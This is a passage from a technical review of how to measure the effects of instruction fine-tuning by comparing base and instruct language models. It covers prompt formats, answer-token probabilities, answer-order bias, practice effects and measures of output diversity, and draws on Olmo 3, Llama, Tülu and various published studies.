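A small D on a typical assistant trait, such as politeness or refusal, is therefore weak evidence that assistant training doesn't change the trait. Two families may also differ in D only because one developer put more instruction data into pretraining. Where earlier checkpoints are public, a researcher can roughly estimate the effect that D misses by testing the last checkpoint before midtraining. The estimate is rough because midtraining also includes a lot of maths and code.

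### What the open families publish

*Olmo 3* distinguishes "fully open" models, whose developers publish training data as well as weights, from "open-weight" models, whose developers publish little beyond the final weights. Fully open models include Olmo, Stanford's Marin, Apertus and LLM360's K2-V2. Most popular model families are open-weight.

| Family | Pretraining data | Fine-tuning data | Checkpoints |
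|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Public | Public | Many from pretraining, and one from each fine-tuning stage |
| Tülu 3, built on Llama 3.1 | Not public | Public | Meta's base model, and one from each fine-tuning stage |
| Llama 3.1 | Not public | Not public | Base and instruct |
| Qwen 3 | Not public | Not public | Instruct, with base models for some sizes only |
| Gemma 3 | Not public | Not public | Base and instruct |

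A researcher can measure D with any pair in the table, but with Llama, Qwen or Gemma can't count how much assistant-like text the base model was trained on. Tülu 3's fine-tuning is fully open to inspection, but its base model's training data is not. That is often good enough, since the comparison is about the fine-tuning. Olmo 3 is the best choice for also finding the cause of a change, because its stage checkpoints show when the change appeared.

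### Models with no public base version

Some developers release an instruct model but keep its base model private. Qwen 3 32B has no public base version, and Binz and colleagues note that the latest Qwen generations lack public base models in the larger sizes. In their tests, Qwen2.5-72B, from an older generation, best predicted people's behaviour. Nobody outside Alibaba can check whether a newer large Qwen base model would do better, or how much fine-tuning changed it.

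If a smaller base model, or one from the previous generation, were substituted for the instruction-tuned model's own base, the difference between the two models would also include the effects of size or new pretraining data, and there would be no way to subtract them.

The problem is worse for closed models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't give the public access to the base versions of their current GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Outsiders therefore can't calculate D for the assistants that most people use. Any claim that alignment fine-tuning gave ChatGPT a certain opinion or habit is an extrapolation from other models, unless it comes from someone with inside access.

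Researchers with inside access can sometimes make a different comparison. The helpful-only study compared ordinary versions of Claude with versions trained to comply with every request, including two of Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison helps show the effects of harmlessness training, but both versions have been fine-tuned, so the result isn't D. The researchers also found that helpful-only models from different sources varied drastically in how often they gave harmful or hostile answers to innocent questions. They couldn't trace the reason because the training details weren't public.

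### A record for Olmo 3 7B

The following record covers Olmo 3 7B Base and Olmo 3 7B Instruct, using Ai2's report and model cards.

| Check | What Ai2 documents | Consequence for D |
|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | The final version of Olmo-3-1025-7B, after 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining and 50 billion of long-context training | None |
| Descent | From this base, by way of the Think model's SFT checkpoint | Disqualifies the pair for claims about chat training alone |
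| Long-context training | Before the base release | None |
| Merging | None for the 7B base | None |
| Text from other models | Answers from GPT-4.1, Qwen3 32B and others | D may include traits copied from them |
| Fine-tuning stages | Reasoning SFT, chat SFT on about 2.15 million prompts, DPO on about 260,000, then reinforcement learning | D combines all four |
| Data and stage checkpoints | Public, with an error on one card | Anyone can check the data |
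| Assistant-like text in the base | 6% instruction data and 8% reasoning in midtraining | Probably too close to zero for assistant traits |
| Stated targets | Include tool use and short, direct answers | Shorter answers don't count as a side effect |

Even this unusually complete record has gaps. Researchers can read every answer that Qwen3 32B wrote for the preference data, but they can't tell whether a habit in those answers was a side effect of Qwen's fine-tuning, because Qwen3 32B has no public base model. The data cutoff is also unclear, because the base model's card gives December 2024, while the report describes a midtraining source that Ai2 kept collecting until June 2025.

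How Ai2 selected the final model is harder to reconstruct. The team ran reinforcement learning from two DPO candidates, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but did better in an informal "vibe test". It then chose the final checkpoint by average score, answer length and another vibe test. People who try out a model informally may well favour a certain tone or personality, and counting features in the training data wouldn't reveal that preference.

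This pair is well suited to studying how Ai2's whole recipe changed the base model. Olmo 3 RL-Zero 7B is a better comparison for studying reinforcement learning alone, because Ai2 trained it from the same base with reinforcement learning but no SFT or DPO.

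## Putting the same question to a base model and an instruct model

Suppose a researcher gives both Olmo 3 7B models the line "Do you like your job?" The instruct model treats it as a message from a user and replies as an AI assistant, perhaps explaining that it doesn't have a job in the usual sense. The base model treats it as part of a document. If the line looks like part of a magazine interview with a nurse, the model writes the nurse's reply, and if it looks like part of a questionnaire, the model may write the next question. Because the models perform different tasks with the same text, D would reflect both the difference between the tasks and the effect of fine-tuning.

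The comparison is least reliable for questions about the model itself. In a chat with an instruct model, "you" nearly always means the assistant. For a base model, it means whichever person the surrounding text suggests, and a small change in wording can change that person from a nurse to a teenager. Someone who gives both models a personality questionnaire may therefore be comparing one assistant with many imaginary respondents. Questions that don't refer to the model, such as "Can fish feel pain?", are safer, but the base model's answer will still depend on whether the text resembles a biology exam or an anglers' forum.

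Naming a speaker in the prompt gives both models much the same task. For example, both can complete the sentence "A retired teacher, asked whether fish feel pain, answered". But D then measures a change in the models' predictions of what a retired teacher would say, which may not be the trait the researcher cares about.

### Plain text or chat template

An instruct model normally receives its input in a chat template, the special markers that divide a conversation into system, user and assistant turns. A base model normally receives plain text. Testing each model in its usual format shows how the two behave in practice, but it changes the format along with the weights. A crossed design separates the two by testing both models in both formats. Here is an invented example, in which the score is the share of "yes" answers:

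| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Instruct | 0.48 | 0.55 |

D is 0.09 (0.55 − 0.46) when each model gets its usual format, 0.02 when both get plain text, and 0.05 when both get the template. Most of the original difference therefore depends on the template. A researcher studying what users of the chat assistant will see should still report 0.09, while one studying what changed in the weights should report 0.02 and 0.05.

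None of the four combinations of model and prompt format is neutral. Plain text lacks the chat format the instruct model was tuned on, which may weaken some of its assistant habits. The chat template contains markers that the base model may never have seen in training. If its pretraining data included chats, the template is instead a strong cue to behave like an assistant. Some templates also insert a default system message telling the model that it is a helpful assistant, so the researcher has to check the exact text the model receives.

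Shapira and colleagues used this crossed design in their study of 120 pairs, and their main result held whichever format both models received. They ended every prompt with the opening of a data record, `{"decision": "`, so that the natural next token was a decision, even for a model that only continues documents.

### Answer-token mass

That kind of prompt allows a researcher to score a model without generating any text. The prompt stops exactly where the answer should begin, and the researcher reads off the probability of each permitted answer as the next token. The sum of these probabilities is the answer-token mass. Dividing by it gives a normalised score:

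normalised yes = p(yes) / ( p(yes) + p(no) ).

Normalising makes models comparable when they put different amounts of probability on other continuations, but it can also hide how little of a model's output the score describes. In the next example, which is invented, the prompt's "worked examples" are a few solved questions placed before the real one. For simplicity, adding them does not change the instruct model's figures.

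| Prompt | Model | Yes | No | Mass | Normalised yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | Base | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Question alone | Instruct | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| With worked examples | Base | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| With worked examples | Instruct | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.55 |

With the question alone, D is −0.05, so fine-tuning seems to have made the model slightly less likely to say yes. With worked examples, D is +0.09, which suggests the opposite. A researcher who tried only one prompt and published only the last column would have reported a clear effect, but its direction would have depended on the prompt.

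The first comparison was fragile because half of the base model's probability went to continuations that were neither yes nor no, such as another question. Counting all of that probability as yes would give the base model a yes share of 0.80, and counting it all as no would give 0.30. The same calculation gives 0.54 to 0.56 for the instruct model, so D could lie anywhere from −0.26 to +0.26. With worked examples, the base model's range narrows to 0.42–0.50, and D must be between +0.04 and +0.14.

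The +0.09 may still be wrong, because the examples may have pushed the base model towards "no" as well as teaching it the format. It is safest to report the mass beside every normalised score and to trust a difference only if it holds when the format changes. This difference doesn't, so the researcher can't yet say whether fine-tuning raised or lowered the trait.

The probability mass on the expected answers sometimes looks low only because the program counted one form of each answer. "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space before it are usually different tokens. The researcher should add up the variants for both models, and read the most probable continuations whenever much of the mass is still missing.

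For each type of game, Shapira and colleagues dropped a pair of models if either one put less than 80% of its probability, on average, on the permitted decisions. They tried 14 wordings of the prompt, and only 10 produced enough usable data. When they removed the structured formatting, the probability that the base models put on the permitted decisions fell sharply.

A cutoff like this keeps the scores reliable but changes the sample. The base models that pass handle structured prompts well, probably because they saw more code or instruction data in pretraining, and they may be the ones that already resemble assistants. A study that uses a cutoff should therefore list the pairs it excluded and repeat the analysis with other cutoffs, as Shapira and colleagues did.

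### Instructions alone or worked examples

The simplest prompt is the instruction alone, which also keeps other people's answers out of the text. But base models often don't follow instructions, as GPT-3's reply to the frog-story request showed. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) report in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that base models also repeat the question, add background, or give answers that people find incoherent or unhelpful.

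Including worked examples in the prompt reduces this problem. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) compared 90 models fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral with their base models on a range of language and reasoning tasks. Without examples, the base version of Llama 2 13B scored close to random guessing. With examples, its results across tasks correlated significantly with those of the instruction-tuned versions. On a set of tasks unlike those in the fine-tuning data, the tuned models solved only what the base model could also solve with examples. Testing the base model with instructions alone would therefore have made fine-tuning appear to add abilities that the base model largely already had.

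Bigoulaeva and colleagues nevertheless avoid subtracting one score from the other, calling a direct comparison unfair because the base model sees a few examples of a task while the tuned model has trained on many. But a correlation can't replace D. If fine-tuning added 20 points to every score, the correlation would be perfect and D would still be 20. Their experiments also cover only abilities, so they don't show whether examples bring out a base model's opinions or habits equally well.

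When measuring a trait, the researcher should give both models the same examples, which Harmon and colleagues didn't do in their study of forgetting. The examples should also be unrelated to the trait. Before asking whether fish feel pain, a prompt could include a few questions about capital cities, with equal numbers of yes and no answers. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) cites earlier findings that the order of the examples alone can change a model's most likely answer, so the examples are worth shuffling too.

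Examples copied from an assistant cause a different problem, which Lin and colleagues' 2023 experiments illustrate. They tested whether a prompt could replace fine-tuning. Their prompt combined a system prompt, adapted from the one for Llama 2's chat model, with three question-and-answer examples, about 1,000 tokens in all. The answers imitated ChatGPT's style, with an engaging opening, a numbered list and a closing summary. In one example, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer offers comfort, constructive advice and a clear ethical warning.

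With this prompt, the base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 out of 5 across six qualities, as scored by OpenAI's GPT models, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's own instruct model. The prompt worked well for getting a helpful assistant from a base model, but it would be a very poor way to measure D for some traits. The table uses the paper's results for Llama 2 7B, whose chat version scored 5.00 for safety and wrote 247 words per answer.

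| Base model's prompt | Safety | D for safety | Words | D for words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template with no examples | 1.57 | +3.43 | 162 | +85 |
| Plain examples | 1.97 | +3.03 | 87 | +160 |
| System prompt and 3 assistant-style examples | 4.29 | +0.71 | 200 | +47 |
| System prompt and 8 assistant-style examples | 4.97 | +0.03 | 179 | +68 |

D for safety falls almost to zero in the last row, even though neither model's weights change between rows. This is because the prompt already supplies the behaviour that fine-tuning would otherwise have added. Plain examples increase D for length, because the base model imitates their short answers. Either kind of prompt can be used, as long as its examples don't display the trait being tested.

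The same applies to examples that another model writes. In one set-up, Bigoulaeva and colleagues trained a model to write worked examples and then gave these to the base model. That was reasonable for testing abilities, but in a study of tone or opinion it would bring the tuned model's habits into the base model's prompt.

### Reading probabilities or sampling text

A researcher can get the distribution of a model's answers either from its next-token probabilities or by asking the same question many times. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) used both approaches in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* to test whether models know statistics about the United States population. A typical prompt asked whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana. They could inspect the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for models with public weights, and repeat the question and count the answers for closed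 models.

Reading probabilities takes little compute and involves no sampling error. When both models are about evenly split, 100 sampled answers from each give D a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than a difference of 0.05. Reducing the standard error to 0.014 takes about 2,500 answers from each model.

However, the probabilities describe only the first token of an answer, and fine-tuning seems to change openings more than anything else. Lin and colleagues had a Llama 2 chat model answer 1,000 prompts. At every position, they gave the base model the chat model's answer so far and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. That token was the base model's top choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The differences were concentrated near the start of the answer and in words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". So if an instruct model opens with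 a courteous phrase before its yes or no, a score based on the first token can miss its answer.

(The high agreement shouldn't be taken to mean that the two models would write nearly the same answers independently. The base model was continuing the chat model's text at every step, and one changed word such as "cannot" can reverse a reply.)

Sampling shows what a reader would see, and it is the only practical method for long answers or reasoning models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite evidence that a model's multiple-choice answers to survey questions don't always match its free-form answers. When the two methods give different results, the researcher should say which behaviour the claim is about.

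Sampling also requires a temperature, which controls how strongly it favours the most probable tokens. At temperature *t*, each probability is raised to the power 1/*t* and then rescaled, so a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. When the base and instruct models have normalised shares of 0.60 and 0.55 for yes, D is −0.05 at a temperature of 1 and −0.09 at 0.5. At 0, each model always gives its most probable answer, which is yes for both, so D is 0. With the worked examples, the base model's share for yes is 0.46, so at a temperature of 0 it always answers no, the instruct model always answers yes, and D is +1. Lower temperatures also make answers less varied, so both models need the same setting, and 1 is the natural choice for estimating a distribution.

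### Refusals and unusable answers

Sampled text has to be turned into scores, and base and instruct models tend to produce different kinds of unusable answers. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compares people's ratings of short invented cases with ratings by language models. The models received the same wording as the human participants, plus an instruction to reply with only a number. Between 0.2% and 0.8% of the human responses were invalid, depending on the group. Base models produced invalid responses significantly more often than instruct models, and tended to list several options instead of choosing one. A few of the instruct models' invalid responses were refusals, such as replies that the model couldn't make a hiring decision.

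A base model that writes "1, 2, 3, 4, 5" has probably continued the questionnaire instead of answering it. A scoring program that takes the first number will record this as the lowest rating, and if this happens often, fine-tuning will appear to have raised the ratings. A refusal may be something fine-tuning was meant to produce, or a side effect worth reporting separately.

Dropping unusable answers can reverse a result. Suppose that 100 samples from a base model contain 60 yeses and 40 noes, while 100 from its instruct model contain 45 yeses, 5 noes and 50 refusals. If the researcher drops the refusals, 90% of the instruct model's remaining answers are yes, and D is +0.30. If the researcher keeps them, yes falls from 60% of the base model's samples to 45% of the instruct model's, and D is −0.15. Both figures are correct, but the first covers only yes and no answers, while the second shows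 the change in how often a user would get a yes. A table with separate columns for yes, no, refusal and other output lets readers calculate either.

### Answer order and labels

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but a model can respond to the labels instead of the content. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this on 43 models, with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, using 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey. They labeled the choices A, B and so on, measured the probability each model gave each letter, and then repeated the questions with the choices in different orders.

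They define A-bias for a question with *k* choices as

P("A") − 1/k,

where the probability is an average over the different orders. A model that responded only to the content would score zero, since every answer appears beside the letter A equally often. All the models showed substantial A-bias, and it was especially strong in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Instruction-tuned models had about as much of it as base models.

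Subtracting one score from the other cancels the bias only if both models in the pair have the same amount of it on that question, and a similar level of bias across many models doesn't guarantee this. Suppose neither model leans toward yes or no on a question, but the base model picks A 70% of the time and the instruct model picks it 60% of the time. If A stands for yes, D is 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10. If A stands for no, D is 0.40 − 0.30 = +0.10. Averaging D over both orders gives the correct value, zero.

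Once Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over orders in this way, the base models' answers became almost perfectly even across the choices, regardless of the question or the model's size. Most of the earlier variation between base models had come from the order and labels of the choices. The instruct models' answers varied more from question to question, but they didn't consistently move closer to the Census figures. Fine-tuning seemed to bring a clear improvement only among the larger models, and even GPT-4's answers were closer to the Census figures than to an even split on just 6 of the 25 questions.

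These results cast doubt on comparisons that use a single fixed order. Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that human feedback shifted models towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that this finding could be an artefact of the biases. They show that this is possible, but they don't rule out a real shift in opinion.

Two choices can be put in two orders, and four choices in 24. Averaging over every order controls for the model's preference for a letter or position, because each answer takes each place equally often. An even split after averaging is still ambiguous, because the base model might treat the options as equally likely or might be unable to connect a letter to the answer beside it.

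### Practice on the test task

Choosing a letter in a multiple-choice question is a skill that models acquire later than some other ways of retrieving the same fact. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks when facts become retrievable during pretraining. Retrieval by completing a sentence or filling in a blank emerged at about step 70,000, by answering open questions at 85,000, and by multiple choice at 99,000. Retrieval by judging whether a statement is true emerged only in the long-context stage, after the main pretraining run. A true-or-false question may therefore fail to elicit a fact that the same base model would readily supply when completing a sentence.

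Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt measured how much such practice affects test scores in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). They studied 56 base models, comparing those trained before November 2023 with those trained after, when developers were starting to mention instruction data and benchmark-guided choices in their pretraining reports. For the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

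The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. Both gaps fell to about half a point. To check the explanation, they took only older models and fine-tuned some of them on this data. This recreated gaps of about 9 and 22 points, which again disappeared after they fine-tuned the rest.

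Changing the question format had a similar effect without any training. On ARC, a set of school science questions, newer and older models did equally well when the researchers scored the probability of each full answer as a continuation of the question. When they labeled the same answers A to D and asked for a letter, the newer models scored 12 points higher. On MMLU, switching from letters to full answers shrank the gap from about 7 points to less than 1. The newer models' advantage came mostly from being better at multiple choice, with little sign that they knew more.

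These experiments compared newer models with older ones, never a base model with its own instruct model. It is fairly safe to infer that the results also apply to such a pair, because an instruct model has normally had far more practice at answering questions than its base. If D is large when the answers are letters and close to zero when they are written out in full, this difference in practice is the likely reason. The full answers should be about equally long, since length affects their total probability.

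A researcher can also apply the correction by practice here, by fine-tuning the base model and the instruct model on the same set of multiple-choice questions before measuring the trait in both. The practice questions don't need to cover the test's topic, since the multiple-choice data also removed the gap on ARC, but they do need to match the test's format. On MMLU Pro, which has ten choices per question, practice on mostly four-choice questions only reduced the gap from 3.6 points to 2.4. When the test was cut to four choices, practice reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6.

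### Can preparation destroy the trait?

Fine-tuning a base model before testing it changes the model, and may remove or create the difference under study. This is a minor worry for knowledge tests, because a practice set on other questions is unlikely to teach the answers, but a serious one for tests of opinions, tone or refusals. The maths-only training in the helpful-only study suggests that practice could give a base model some of the assistant's character, or weaken part of what alignment fine-tuning had given the instruct model. Practice can even harm ordinary skills. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that it lowered the test scores of several models until they reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights.

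A researcher can check for such damage by measuring the trait in a second way that needs little practice, such as the probability of a full-sentence continuation, before and after the practice. If the base model's score on this measure stays the same while its multiple-choice score changes, the practice has probably taught it only the format. If both change, the practised model no longer represents the original well. The researcher can also test copies of both models after, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 practice questions. A difference due to format should level off once the models have learned to choose a letter. If D keeps changing after that, this suggests that the practice is still altering the trait.

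Worked examples don't change the model's weights, so they are the better first choice for most traits. A version of the same objection applies to them, as Lin and colleagues' safety scores show, but a researcher can replace a prompt and test again within minutes. The researcher can swap the examples' answers, change their topics and remove their polite phrases to find out which parts of the prompt the result depends on.

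A base model's probabilities under a stated prompt are a definite property of the model, and fine-tuning can change them, even if the model has no opinion about fish apart from the text that precedes the question. It can continue the writing of an angler or a biologist, and no prompt reveals which of them it "really" agrees with. Comparing the base and instruct models therefore supports a claim about the prompts used, for example that under four formats, with neutral examples and both answer orders, the instruct model answered yes between 5 and 9 percentage points more often than the base model.

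## Measuring changes in variety, confidence and writing style

A finding such as "the instruct model answered yes 5 to 9 points more often" compares two averages. Fine-tuning can also change the spread of a model's answers without changing their average. Suppose a researcher repeatedly asks both models for a random integer from 0 to 10. If the base model gives each number equally often and the instruct model always gives 5, both models' answers average 5. D for the average is then zero, even though only the base model's answers vary.

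### Measures of spread

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its answers. If *p* is the share of each answer, then

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

In this example, the base model's eleven equally common numbers have an entropy of 3.46 bits and the instruct model's single repeated number has an entropy of 0, so D for entropy is −3.46 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of answers, which is 11 for the base model and 1 for the instruct model. A model that gives one answer 80% of the time and two others 10% of the time each has an effective number of 1.9.

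Entropy doesn't depend on which answers are common. A model that favours 7 can have the same entropy as one that favours 2, and for a question with one right answer the ideal entropy is zero. Where a reference distribution exists, such as an even split or the answers that people give, it's better to measure the distance from it. One such measure is chi-squared,

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E,

where *O* is how often an answer occurred and *E* is how often the reference predicts it. With 1,500 answers and 11 equally likely numbers, *E* is about 136. A truly random generator scores about 10 on average. A model that said 7 on 900 occasions and each other number on 60 would score about 4,700. The score grows with the number of answers, so two models need the same number for a fair comparison.

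Counting distinct texts doesn't work for poems or essays, because hardly any two are identical. Researchers instead convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that another network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compute the cosine similarity of every pair of texts, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, and take the average. Other measures count distinct sequences of words, so they measure variety in wording more than in meaning.

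### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) is the most direct test of spread in base and instruct models. It compares Llama 3.1 Base, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four instruct versions of each size: Meta's Llama-Instruct, and Tülu 3 after SFT, after DPO and after its full recipe. West and Potts count these as four recipes, although the three Tülu 3 versions are stages of one. All four start from the same base family, so the results may not carry over to Qwen or Gemma.

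In the first task, each model generated single random integers from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The base models came fairly close to an even split, though a true random generator came much closer. The instruct models strongly favored 7, and their χ² values, which measure deviation from an even split, were roughly ten or more times those of the base models. Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time, while the SFT version deviated least of the fine-tuned models. The base models also chose 7 more often than any other number, as people tend to, so fine-tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing preference.

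West and Potts then asked for ten random numbers in one reply. The table gives χ² for the pooled numbers.

| Model | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.9 | 29.2 |
| Tülu SFT | 52.3 | 21.8 |
| Tülu DPO | 100.8 | 22.9 |
| Tülu full recipe | 129.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-Instruct | 115.1 | 43.6 |

At 8B, the base model is again by far the most even. At 70B, all three Tülu versions are more even than the base model, so fine-tuning appears to have made the larger model better at randomness.

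The reversal occurs because the instruct models tend not to repeat numbers. Ten random draws from 11 numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. The most common number of repeats was three for the base models and the random generator, but zero for every instruct model. A sequence without repeats uses ten of the 11 numbers, so the pooled counts come out nearly even regardless of their order. But such a sequence is easier to predict, because after nine different numbers only two remain, and an observer can guess the next one half the time. χ² on pooled counts can't detect this, so a test of randomness also needs a measure that depends on order.

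Predictability is a disadvantage in games where an opponent can exploit it. West and Potts had the models play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that read the model's next-token probabilities and countered its most likely move. In hide-and-seek, the program searched the most likely hiding place. Scores are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | 70B |
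|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base models did best in every column but were still far from random. In rock-paper-scissors, they typically gave their most likely move a probability of about one half, compared with one third for a random player. In some rounds, the 70B Llama-Instruct gave one move a probability close to 1. The instruct models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people often do.

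The last task was writing four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, people compared pairs drawn from 15 poems, five each from the 70B base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tülu model. They judged originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate sets of comparisons. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics and the most pleasant on none. It wrote the most preferred poem on one topic, but its poems had a median preference rank of only 10.5 out of 15. Preference correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08), so training on preferences would presumably favour pleasant poems over original ones. The instruct models' poems also resembled each other. All five coffee poems by one of these models contained the words "lifting fog", and three began with the same line. The contest was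 small, with 720 comparisons in total.

Llama-Instruct and the base models differed in their prompts as well as their weights. The base models received the instruction as plain text, sometimes reworded, while Llama-Instruct received its chat template and a system message describing it as an expert at following instructions. This difference may account for part of the gap, since *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites evidence that chat templates themselves reduce variety. Testing each model with both prompt formats would show how much of the gap comes from the weights.

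### Variety across training methods

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) prompted much of the interest in this subject. It reported that RLHF generalised better than SFT to unfamiliar kinds of prompts but produced less varied output. The paper compared two stages of fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure any changes SFT had already made to the base model.

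Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) extended this comparison to newer methods in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, with SFT, then trained separate copies of the result with PPO, DPO and two more recent preference-training methods, KTO and ORPO. The methods barely differed in their average score across three measures of variety, but on the embedding measure alone, every method except ORPO scored lower than SFT. Combining several measures into one score can therefore hide the effect under study.

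*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compared Olmo 3 models, starting from the base model, using 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks. The average embedding distance between answers fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.11 for the Instruct model. The effective number of different answers, computed from the embeddings, fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

On a story-writing task, the Think model used more varied wording than the base model but told more similar stories. Its score for distinct word sequences was 0.80, compared with 0.23 for the base model, while its embedding distance, which measures variety of meaning, was 0.20, compared with 0.54. The settings may explain part of the difference in wording, because all models ran at a temperature of 0.6, below the 1.0 that Ai2 recommends for the base model, and base models often repeat themselves at low temperatures.

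The fine-tuned models' stories were less varied than the base model's, but a language model acting as judge preferred them more than 97% of the time. Models trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no reward for good stories, kept nearly all the base model's variety on this task, but the judge preferred their stories in only about half of the comparisons.

Some of the drop in variety comes from the model making fewer mistakes. On school maths problems, the base model was right in 56% of attempts and the Think model in 93%, but both models solved over 90% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Wrong answers differ from one another and from the right one, so a more reliable model's answers will look less varied even if it can use just as many methods. To separate the two effects, the study measured variety again among correct answers only. 83% of the drop remained on a test of following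 formatting instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems. Where correct answers can be identified, a comparison should report variety both among all answers and among correct answers only.

### Similar answers from different models

A related claim is that different assistants have become more alike. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, and most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

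Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that 0.8 is only high compared with answers to unrelated prompts, which have a similarity of about 0.11. Two answers to the same request already share a topic, a language and usually a length. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Depending on how they identified different ideas, 20% or 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-prompt pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments. The rate for all pairs is still two to three times the rate for different ideas, but this gap is much smaller than the one in the original comparison with unrelated prompts.

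Another gap in the evidence is that neither team has a matched set of human answers. The river metaphor appeared in 90% of the answers that Jiang and colleagues shared for this prompt, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human answers might often use it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but then suspected that language models had written most of them.

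The base model is the more useful reference for measuring the effect of fine-tuning. *Artificial Hivemind* compares models with one another, and high similarity between two assistants could come from fine-tuning or from overlapping pretraining data. If their base models also reached a similarity of 0.8 on the same prompts, fine-tuning wouldn't be needed to explain the assistants' similarity. The comparison would have to exclude base-model continuations that drift off topic, since these lower similarity without adding any ideas.

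### What prompts and sampling settings recover

As with facts that a model seems to have forgotten, missing answers may reappear under a different prompt or sampling setting. If they do, fine-tuning only changed the default output. *PRISM* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning stalls when repeated attempts are variants of one solution. A developer can restore variety far more easily if only the default has changed than if the model has lost the other answers.

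Janiak and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 made every method's answers more varied and less concise, without reducing their factual accuracy. West and Potts raised the temperature of the 8B instruct models until their next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's, but the instruct models' random numbers were still less evenly distributed. Much of the added probability went to tokens that weren't valid answers, so matching two models on entropy doesn't ensure that their valid answers are equally varied.

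Rewording the prompt works better, at least on some measures. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using a plain prompt and five alternatives. The most effective alternative, which described the model as a poet known for startling imagery, raised the effective number of directions that one model's embeddings spread over from 17.4 to 28.9. Among answers whose idea a language model could identify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance, and many more answers became impossible to classify. The prompts clearly made the default answer less common, but the evidence that they brought out more ideas is weak.

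*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) also lists prompting in several languages and inserting random strings for the model to use as a source of randomness. The best known method is Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The reasoning is that fine-tuning favours the most typical single answer because labellers prefer familiar text, but asking for a distribution requires the model to give alternatives too.

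The probabilities may not be what makes Verbalized Sampling work. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with simply asking a model to list all the answers it could. After 100 answers to a set of simple questions, the plain request had covered 92% of the valid answers with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 93% with GPT-4o, compared with 89% and 78% for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

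Lists have the same weakness as the ten-number sequences, though. A model that sees its earlier answers can avoid repeating them. This improves coverage but doesn't show that the model would choose each answer with a sensible probability if asked again without seeing them. Coverage is therefore good evidence that the model kept its knowledge after fine-tuning, but poor evidence that it kept its original distribution over answers.

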